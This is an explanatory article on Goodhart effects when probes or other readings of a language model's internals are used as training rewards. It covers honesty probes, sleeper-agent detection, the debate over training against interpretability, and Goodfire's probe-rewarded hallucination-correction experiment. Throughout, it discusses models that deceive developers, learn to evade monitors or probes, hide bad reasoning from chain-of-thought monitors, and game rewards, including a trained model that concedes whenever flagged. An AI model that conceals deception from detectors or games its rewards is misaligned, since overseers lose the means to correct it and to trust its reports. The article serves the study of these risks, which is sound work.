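# Goodhart effects when a model's internal value concepts become optimization targets

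## Internal concept signals and Goodhart's law

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Some of those numbers track concepts that a person would recognize, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Researchers can therefore score a trait such as honesty from what happens inside the model as well as from what it writes. They can also train the model to raise that score. But under Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, a measure tends to become less reliable when somebody optimizes it, so this training may make the score a worse measure of honesty.

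### Reading a concept from activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers at every layer, and these vectors are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the vectors as a shared channel. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers.

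Many concepts appear to vary along a straight line in this space, called a concept direction. The simplest way to find one is to collect activations from honest answers and from dishonest ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. A linear probe is a small classifier that does the same job with a little more care. Its score for an activation h is

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With two-number activations for illustration, w = (2, −1), h = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 give a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and so a probability of about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

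Fitting the probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fitted a linear probe at each of six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The researchers labelled each transcript y = +1 if it contained a falsehood and −1 if not, and minimized the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)). This loss is close to zero for a confident correct score and large for a confident wrong one. The language model stayed frozen, which has been the convention since *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method. That paper stressed that its probes only measure the model and do not affect its training. When a model is rewarded for a probe's score, the probe does affect its training.

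The labels used to train a probe determine what it measures, and they often match the concept in its name only roughly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a well-known honesty direction found by placing the same factual statements after two opposing instructions, one of which asks for honesty. The direction is the main axis along which the paired activations differ. According to the same paper, developers often present a probe as a deception probe when it was trained to detect lies. Lying and deception are different properties, since a person can deceive with true statements.

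Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. A flexible enough classifier may also succeed by fitting chance patterns in the data. One check is to train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the real one. The survey adds that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

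Probes need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In symbols, an encoder turns h into a list of coefficients z, a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute values in z)

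The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. The dictionary entries are the autoencoder's features. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "words of praise". These labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a tidy human description without playing the corresponding part in the model's computation. The literature also uses "feature" more loosely, for any internal representation of a concept, including one found with a probe. A score from a probe or an autoencoder feature is an internal signal, and what it is supposed to measure, such as whether an answer is actually honest, is the underlying property.

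### Monitoring, editing and rewarding

The oldest practical use of an internal signal is to watch a model as it runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probes for this purpose with classifiers that are themselves language models; the simplest probe it considers averages w·h over all the tokens of a text. Monitoring can work from surprisingly little. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that their makers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers built a direction from a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, with no example of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores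 a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.)

A developer can also use a concept direction to steer a model, by replacing the activation h with h + αv as the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives this as an advantage of linear probes over more complicated ones, since the vector w that detects a concept can also be added to or subtracted from the activation. Steering changes behaviour without retraining. Other methods make a permanent change by editing the weights.

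The newest use of internal concept signals is as rewards for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire distinguish this use from monitoring and steering. They want to reduce the computation needed to grade free text. A computer can check a sum with almost no computation, but checking the factual claims in a page of text takes a capable grader with a search engine. A probe can learn to imitate that grader with little computation.

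Monitoring, steering and reward put very different amounts of optimization pressure on the signal. Monitoring doesn't change the weights. Steering moves the activations by a chosen amount in a chosen direction. Using the signal as a reward starts a search, over many thousands of responses and weight updates, for whatever raises the score.

### How a score enters training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. The developer collects prompts with such responses and adjusts the weights so that the model gives those responses a higher probability, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model that has only been pretrained may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. The developer can use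 an internal signal as a filter by sampling many responses, keeping those that score well on it, and fine-tuning the model on them.

Preference learning starts from comparisons in which someone marks response y₁ as better than y₂ for a prompt x. It usually assumes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that the probability of preferring y₁ is the sigmoid of r(y₁) − r(y₂). The older method fits a separate reward model to these choices and then trains against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the separate model and uses β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the quality score. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, and β is a constant. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less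 likely, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The formula doesn't depend on who ranked the responses, so a probe can replace the human judge.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. The policy is the model viewed as a distribution over responses, and a rollout is a response sampled from it. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, often using an output-based reward model, which scores only the text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights, because text consists of discrete tokens. A policy gradient avoids this problem by making rollouts with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. If four responses to a prompt earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the update weights them by +0.4, 0, −0.1 and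 −0.3. The reward enters the update only as a number, and no gradient passes back through whatever computed it. Some defenders of training on probes rely heavily on this point.

Nearly all such training includes a brake. The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a cost for moving away from the reference model:

objective = average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Lambert reports that most implementations still used this penalty in 2026. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If one response earns two points more than another, this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about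 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues say the main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

The KL penalty does not fully protect an internal signal, because it compares distributions over text, and two networks can produce the same text through different internal computations. A model's text can therefore stay close to the reference model's while its activations move away from those the researchers used to fit the probe. An output-based reward model does not have this problem, because it scores the text with a network that training does not change. One remedy is to compute the score from a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues do.

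### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes, is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant proposed four separate mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out further. For them a Goodhart effect is a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Applied to an honesty probe, the four are:

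- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. The top-scoring answer out of a thousand is there partly because it is honest and partly because the probe happened to overrate it.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Training drives the score to ten times anything in the probe's data, where nobody has checked what a high score means.
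- Causal: an intervention moves the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Honest answers in the probe's data were also calm in tone, and pushing along the direction makes the model calmer and no more honest.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. A model with something to gain from deceiving its developers produces deceptive answers that the probe scores as honest.

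Several of these Goodhart effects can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. Garrabrant's test for the causal kind is whether the effect appears when one intervenes to raise the proxy, but disappears when one only selects cases where the proxy is already high. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but steering is now one, because adding αv to an activation raises the probe's score by construction, whether or not the model becomes more honest. The adversarial kind depends on what the model can do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how output-based reward models fail under optimization pressure. They judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

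### The regressional case in numbers

The regressional form is the only one with a simple general formula. Suppose each answer has a true honesty value V, and the probe reports S = V + N, where N is noise independent of V. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero. The best estimate of V from S is a straight line through zero, with slope equal to the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Since N is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of V, so

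expected V, given S = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

If value and noise both have variance 1, the multiplier is one half, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected honesty of 2. The table keeps the variance of honesty at 1 and changes the noise. Its last two columns suppose that a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. (The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.)

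| Variance of the noise | Multiplier | Expected honesty at a score of 4 | Average top score of 1,000 | Expected honesty of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The noisiest probe yields the highest winning score and the least honest winner, so a rising score is poor evidence of success. Still, the winner is well above average in every row, and choosing the top score remains the right policy. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four forms and also the hardest to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that it seems the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can apply the multiplier to correct the estimate. Someone who does not know them can optimize one measure and check the result with a second whose errors are independent of the first's.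 Researchers try to do this with a held-out probe, which they keep out of training and use only to test the trained model.

This reassuring result depends largely on the assumption that the noise is normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse. The formula also applies to selection from a fixed pool of answers. Training changes the pool, and with an internal signal it can also change the activations that the probe reads, so the noise may not stay independent or keep the same variance.

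### The dispute

Developers and safety researchers disagree about whether and how to optimize a model against readings of its own concepts. Critics call this practice "the most forbidden technique".

Some would keep internal signals out of training altogether. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) argued that interpretability tools need to serve as the held-out test set for alignment. Goodfire, in *intentional design*, takes the opposite view, that developers should use what they can read inside a model to guide what it learns. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* defends a middle position, that the real problem is training on every reliable method available, so developers may train on some signals if they hold others back. Others would leave the internal score out of the reward and change the concept directly, by steering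 activations or editing the model.

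## The case against training on an internal signal

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that optimizing against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces more aligned thoughts, but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

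Training against a probe can reduce lying and also leave the probe unable to detect the lies that remain. Suppose that 500 of a model's 1,000 rollouts contain a lie, and that a probe flags 99% of those and no honest rollouts. If training eliminates only the flagged rollouts, 505 remain, of which 5 contain a lie. Lying has fallen from 50% of responses to about 1%, but the probe now catches none of it. The remaining lies are the ones the probe missed at the start, so this can happen without the model learning a new way to lie.

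In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule. Its central passage distinguishes a model's final output X, the method M that produced it, and the technique T that researchers use to analyse M. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on X and never on M or T, because they use T to find out that the model is misbehaving. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they lose the ability to see what the model is doing "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on". Byrnes (2026) quotes this passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

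Byrnes, a safety researcher, calls this argument "100% right" but allows two exceptions. The first is interpretability tools thorough enough to detect bad thoughts wherever they occur in the model, which Byrnes considers unlikely. The second is a system that keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. A reward computed from the beliefs would then update only the desires, so no gradient would change how the beliefs look to the probe. Byrnes later added that if a deceptive plan escaped the probe, the reward would still make that plan more common. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way, so Byrnes supports the prohibition for them.

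In February 2026, Goodfire announced $150 million of new funding and published its plan to guide training with interpretability. In the LessWrong comments on *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), a critic described the company's business as measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder. The critic also defended "guess-and-check", Goodfire's name for the practice it wants to replace, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. The critic considered this slow loop one of the best assurances available that nobody has optimized a model's internals to look good.

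Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, replied that a risky setting such as a frontier training run would first need a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. McGrath also thought the leading AI companies were unlikely to be customers, but did not rule them out. The critic welcomed both statements but still thought one of those companies might buy Goodfire.

### The premises

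The argument rests on four premises:

1. The detector is imperfect, so some bad reasoning does not trigger it.
2. Training favours whatever lowers the penalty, including bad reasoning that falls in this gap.
3. The developer cannot see the gap, because the detector was the means of seeing it.
4. Losing the detector costs more than the improvement in behaviour is worth.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that today's detectors are imperfect. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such research but reports not trusting any lie detector. This premise is empirical, and better tools could in principle make it false.

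How strongly training favours the gap is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on the method. Goodfire concedes that if a developer naively sends gradients through a probe, the model learns to fool it. But williawa (2026) points out in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* that Yudkowsky's statement leaves open the relative size of the two effects. Suppose a probe for reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the task) flags 16 of 32 early rollouts. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 went unflagged because the model did not cheat, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honest work.

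That reasoning is sound for the first batch of training but may fail in later ones. Knight Lee, in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, compares the process to natural selection. Interpretability tools remove the bad behaviours they catch, further training for capability produces new ones, and the cycle repeats until the behaviours that remain are the ones the tools miss. williawa also accepts that the argument from an accurate probe would probably fail against a superintelligence actively working out how to subvert the probe. Experience with written reasoning supports the worry. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) recounts that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can leave bad behaviour there that the monitor cannot detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that, all else equal,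 developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice".

With a single detector, the developer almost by definition can't tell whether training worked. If the probe stops detecting lies during training, the model may have stopped lying, or the probe may no longer register its lies. Several detectors may share blind spots, and only experiments can show whether they do. There is some reason to expect so. In an account of its plans, Goodfire notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the tools can be.

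The last premise combines an empirical estimate with a judgement about which mistakes matter most. It is also the most distinctive part of the critics' case, because the other three premises could all be true of a method that was still worth using.

### What it costs to lose a detector

Developers keep a test set out of training so that they can tell whether a model has learned a task or only memorized examples. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants interpretability to be the test set for alignment, with the usual alignment methods as the training set. He writes that training a production model directly on interpretability outputs "destroys the independence of their signal". He adds that consulting the test too often between rounds of training also leaks information about it, though much more slowly. The guess-and-check loop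 that Goodfire's critic defended therefore also makes the detector less reliable to some extent.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a search for a French speaker. One person asks people to translate a phrase into French until somebody can, and finds a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say the phrase in French. The first passer-by looks it up with ChatGPT and takes the money. The same test became uninformative once Bob attached a reward to passing it.

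*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarizes MacDermott's numerical version of the argument, in which 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to pass it without being aligned. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards every model that fails ends up with an aligned one half the time. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, the model learns to pass, but the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%.

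The advantage depends on having a good test and being able to retrain from scratch when a model fails it. Only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer would need between five and six training runs on average, which is a lot to ask of a company training its largest model. MacDermott also concedes that the figures may be too optimistic. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

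A commenter on williawa's post gave a more general condition for when training on the detector pays. Let p_c be the chance that a model is misaligned and the detector catches it, and p_u the chance that it is misaligned and the detector misses it. A developer who discards every caught model ends up with a misaligned one with probability

p_u / (1 − p_c)

Training on the detector is better than just discarding the models it catches only if it leaves a smaller chance of undetected misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models are aligned, 36% are misaligned and catchable, and 4% are misaligned and uncatchable. Discarding the catchable models leaves 4 misaligned models in every 64, or 6.25%. Now suppose that training on the detector instead makes two thirds of the catchable models aligned and the other third uncatchable. The share of aligned models rises from 60% to 84%, but the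 remaining 16% are misaligned and undetected. The developer is then more than twice as likely to release a misaligned model as one who used the detector only to discard. With these figures, training on the detector is better only if fewer than 1 in 16 of the catchable models become uncatchable.

This calculation is the clearest example of the critics' asymmetry, in which a modest rate of concealment can outweigh a large improvement in average behaviour. williawa objected that it treats each model as wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, whereas a real model behaves well at some times and badly at others. The objection matters most for everyday faults. For example, most people would accept a weaker flattery detector if the model flattered its users in 1% of conversations instead of 30%. The all-or-nothing assumption fits better when the concern is a model that conceals a lasting aim, since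 one undetected case could do great harm.

It is also unclear how much developers would lose by training on an internal signal. Nanda considers it unsettled whether interpretability is useful as a test set at all, and describes its role in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental, with no conclusion depending on it. If the detector would not have caught a deceptive model anyway, spoiling it does little harm. Critics of such training therefore have to argue from what the tools may become, and Amodei hopes that interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The loss may also be only partial, because the developer still has the earlier weights. Lee wants companies to evaluate the version from before such training and make it as widely available as the new one.

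### Honesty and toxicity

The argument is much stronger for some properties than for others. It is weaker for toxicity, because toxicity is a property of text. If a developer trains a model against a toxicity probe and the probe stops working, a person or an output-based classifier can still find toxicity in the responses. The developer can therefore see that the probe's readings no longer match the model's behavior, and has lost only an easier alternative to reading the responses.

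Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. If a model falsely reports that its code passed every test, the logs will expose the falsehood but won't show whether the model was mistaken or lying. Other claims, such as a model's account of its own intentions, can't be checked against logs at all. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable. *AGI Ruin* argues that stronger systems could choose their visible outputs to mislead people, even about how capable they are. A developer who makes an honesty probe unreliable by training on it may therefore have no other good evidence of whether the model is honest.

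The gap may also be wider for honesty. Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. A system with its own objectives deceives people because, in its situation, deceiving them furthers those objectives. It can arrive at deception by combining general reasoning steps, none of which looks deceptive in isolation. Training against every recognizable sign of deception removes the signs but leaves deception just as useful to the system.

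Factual accuracy falls between the two, because a grader with a search engine can check many claims. That makes Goodfire's rewards for avoiding false statements an easier case than a reward for honesty about intentions.

### The reply that all training uses proxies

Nanda replies that the prohibition is an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that its supporters apply in only one place. All alignment training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. By current convention, developers may train on behaviour, should not train on written reasoning, and mostly ignore internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, because very few things are completely uncorrelated with it.

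Yudkowsky would agree that the problem is general. *AGI Ruin* warns that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system which perfectly maximized their ratings would exploit those errors. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opposes training on human feedback as well, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it rules out most of the methods developers now use. The post argues that those methods have worked fairly well so far, and that current models are helpful and honest in most contexts.

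Bronson Schoen, in a comment on Nanda's post, defended the prohibition without going that far. Schoen's argument depends on having a detector that nobody has trained against. After training on behaviour, a developer can still check what produced it, first the written reasoning and then the internals. After training on the internals, a clean reading may only mean that the model now represents the same bad behaviour in a form the detector misses, and the developer has no earlier stage to check. An honesty probe can therefore be a better proxy than a human rating and still be the wrong thing to train on, because it is the last check available.

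Nanda answered that a model's internals offer many possible checks, and that some may still work when others fail. That would allow a narrower rule that keeps only some of the checks out of training. Nanda and Schoen also disagree about what to do until there is more evidence. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless it has already been shown to lead to concealment, and calls this an "inverted burden of proof". Nanda worries more that untested assumptions will make promising research taboo.

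## The case for using internal features as rewards

Experiments can test the assumptions that worry Nanda. In one such experiment at Goodfire, Prasad and colleagues trained a language model to correct its own factual errors, with rewards from probes on internal activations. They argue that a model's features can be used to supervise behaviour that is impractical to check in other ways.

Prasad and colleagues call a behaviour open-ended if nobody can check it reliably without a language model as judge. Their example is factual accuracy in long answers, which contain about 65 checkable claims on average in their data. They ran these checks once to train the probes, then used the probes for the millions of judgements that reinforcement learning requires.

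### Why features might make a good reward

One argument for using internal features as rewards is that the model already has information about reliability. Pretraining exposes it to both reliable and unreliable writers, and telling them apart helps it predict what comes next. A probe only has to find the model's representation of this difference, which should take fewer labelled examples than learning to recognize falsehoods from scratch.

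In a blog post on the study, Prasad and colleagues offer some guesses about why a model makes a claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. The model also has to write fiction, so it may not treat the task as factual recall. Its later training may have rewarded fluent and confident answers because checking facts was too slow. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the answer.

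The researchers also rely on calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the corrections it scores at 0.8 are good. Their probes were well calibrated on held-out data. The model can therefore get partial credit for a response that is probably good, whereas a yes-or-no reward would give it full credit or none.

Calibration also corrects for the regressional Goodhart effect, at least at the start of training. The expected honesty of a top-scoring answer is only a fraction of a noisy honesty score, but it equals the score from a calibrated probe, because calibration has already multiplied the score by that fraction. However, a probe is calibrated for a particular population of responses, and training changes that population.

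They also argue that a simple probe cannot learn many rules. A reward model with billions of parameters can fit a limited set of human preferences in many ways, some of which fail on new text. A small probe on existing features can learn fewer of these faulty rules. This argument is weaker for the study's probes than it would be for a linear probe. Three of the four are attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and the fourth is a small four-layer transformer. The probe that grades corrections has 32 attention heads and learned from 489,260 labelled examples. It is still tiny compared with the model it reads, but it can learn many more spurious rules than a linear probe, which computes only w·h + b.

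### The training procedure

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Its questions came from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, checked about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported, and left the rest unsettled. The researchers then asked Gemma to respond to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the responses. Before further training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

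These labels trained the four probes. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads everything the model writes and supplies the activations for every probe. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a localization probe marks the stretches that make a checkable claim (AUROC 0.88).
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false (AUROC 0.94). The pipeline flags claims that score at least 0.7.
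3. A separate prompt tells the model that a grader has questioned the claim, and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. After writing that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, for example, the trained model corrected the number to seven.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe, depending on the model's choice, estimates the probability that the response dealt with the error (AUROC 0.88 for each).
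5. The original Gemma judges whether the response is legible and specific. The reward multiplies these yes-or-no judgements by the probe's score, so a vague response earns nothing. An illegible one earns a small penalty.
6. A policy gradient update compares the rewards of the different responses to each claim.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model could collect reward by retracting everything. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted an adjustable penalty λ from the retraction probe's score and multiplied the result by 0.65. After each step they updated the penalty:

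new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If λ is 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 receives a reward of (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, while a correction with the same score can receive the full 0.9. Whenever retractions exceed 40% of valid responses, λ rises, which lowers the reward for retracting. This rule blocks an easy way to exploit the reward, but the researchers had to foresee the problem to add it.

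The run lasted 360 steps of 32,768 responses each, or nearly 12 million responses and roughly 2 billion tokens in total. A KL penalty discouraged drift from a reference model, but the researchers replaced that model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty did not tie the final model to the original one.

### What the training achieved

On 999 held-out questions, the full system reduced hallucinations (false claims, in this study) by 58%. The table breaks this reduction down in percentage points of the original model's total. "In context" means the pipeline inserts each correction into the answer and the model continues writing from there. "Best of 32" means the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the pipeline picks the most common action and then the response with the highest probe score.

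| Set-up | Fewer errors in unaided answers | Effect of corrections in context | Direct fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, monitor and corrections in context | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections in context | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained model, in context, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. After training, it made 15.8 without any help, and this drop is the 10-point improvement in the policy itself. Placing corrections in context cut the number to 9.6, because the model stopped building on its earlier mistakes and perhaps became more careful after seeing itself corrected. The direct fixes are false claims the model then corrected or retracted, minus true claims it wrongly withdrew. Even in the full system, about two thirds of the false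 claims the model still made went unaddressed, mostly because the monitor missed them.

The untrained model with the same monitor achieved 31 points, more than half of the headline figure. Training added another 26, of which 10 appear in the model's ordinary answers and 16 only when the monitor prompts it for corrections. The source of the gain may not matter to a developer who wants a more accurate product, but the 26 points from training, and especially the 10, are the relevant results for a test of optimizing a model's weights against a probe.

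The probes also selected corrections better than the model's own ratings did. In a separate comparison, the untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. Selecting among them with the probes fixed or properly retracted 34.5% of the correctly flagged errors, compared with 21.9% when selecting by Gemma's ratings of its own responses from 1 to 10, and 17% with a single response. (The paper's text puts the gap between probes and ratings at nearly 15 points, but its results table gives 12.6.) Gemma's activations therefore held information about which corrections were good that its ratings did not reflect. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had trained a model with Gemma's ratings as the reward, and it hallucinated more.

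A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, so the researchers counted them. Without corrections in context, the trained model's answers averaged 63.4 claims, against 63.6 for the original. With corrections, the average fell to 59.1, but that drop is too small to explain the improvement, because the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a blind comparison, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

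Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' data. At the Gemini estimate of 3.5 cents per response, grading the roughly 660,000 responses in that data would cost about $23,000, plus the cost of checking 5 million claims. The saving is real, but it would be much smaller for a short training run.

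### The evidence on Goodhart effects

The frozen copy is the study's main safeguard. Gradients cannot reach the trained model through a separate network, so training puts no direct pressure on its activations, and the model can raise its score only by writing different text. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct errors was easier than learning to evade the probe.

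Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations, which could have shifted during training even without direct pressure. They sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them, once with activations from the original model and once with those from the trained model. The success rates were 55.5% and 55.3%, so a developer doesn't have to keep a second model running after training. The researchers also take this as a sign that a model's representations may be more stable under training than critics fear.

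The test could detect a large change in the probes, but not a small one. Using the probes to choose among 32 responses raised the untrained model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. One explanation is that the trained model had already learned most of what it could from the probes. Another is that the probes had become worse at distinguishing its good responses from its bad ones. When choosing among responses changes the success rate so little, two sets of probes can produce nearly the same rate even if they rank the responses differently. Measuring the AUROC of the reward probes on the trained model's responses would help separate these explanations.

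The classification probe also held up, detecting about 62% of false claims before training and 61% after. But this probe was never part of the reward. The model was rewarded for responding well after the probe flagged a claim, not for avoiding flags. The result therefore shows that training on one set of probes left a related monitor intact. The critics' argument is about detectors used as training targets, and this result does not show that a hallucination detector would still work when used that way.

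One side effect does look like a Goodhart effect. After training, the monitor wrongly flags about 1.3 true claims per answer. The untrained model stood by such claims 37% of the time, but the trained model did so only about 0.1% of the time. This happened because only corrections and retractions could earn a positive reward, and the researchers had trained the reward probes only on responses to false claims. A confident "correction" of a true claim was unlike anything in the probes' training data, but it could still score highly. The model learned to raise its reward by conceding whenever a claim was flagged, rather than by recognizing errors.

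The 58% figure already subtracts the true claims lost in this way, which are few compared with the roughly ten false claims the monitor catches per answer. But the damage can spread through an answer. When asked about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail, then retracted its claim that the case existed, and kept retracting its own statements for the rest of the answer. This happened in about 3% of answers with corrections in context.

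Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades. If Gemini regularly accepts a certain kind of false statement, the probes will learn to accept it too, and a model that produces more such statements will appear to improve. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk, but the final grades are still not an independent check on the probes.

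### Training for longer

The main run was also too short to show where the method fails. The share of errors that the model fully corrected was still rising at step 360. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization might change their conclusion.

Goodfire did train the model harder. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that too much training made the model "a bit incoherent and silly", and that the team stopped there. The model became incoherent before it showed any sign of having subverted the probe. McGrath argued that hidden subversion was implausible because the team could check results against Gemini with web search. To pass that check while fooling the probe, the model would have to predict what a stronger model would find online.

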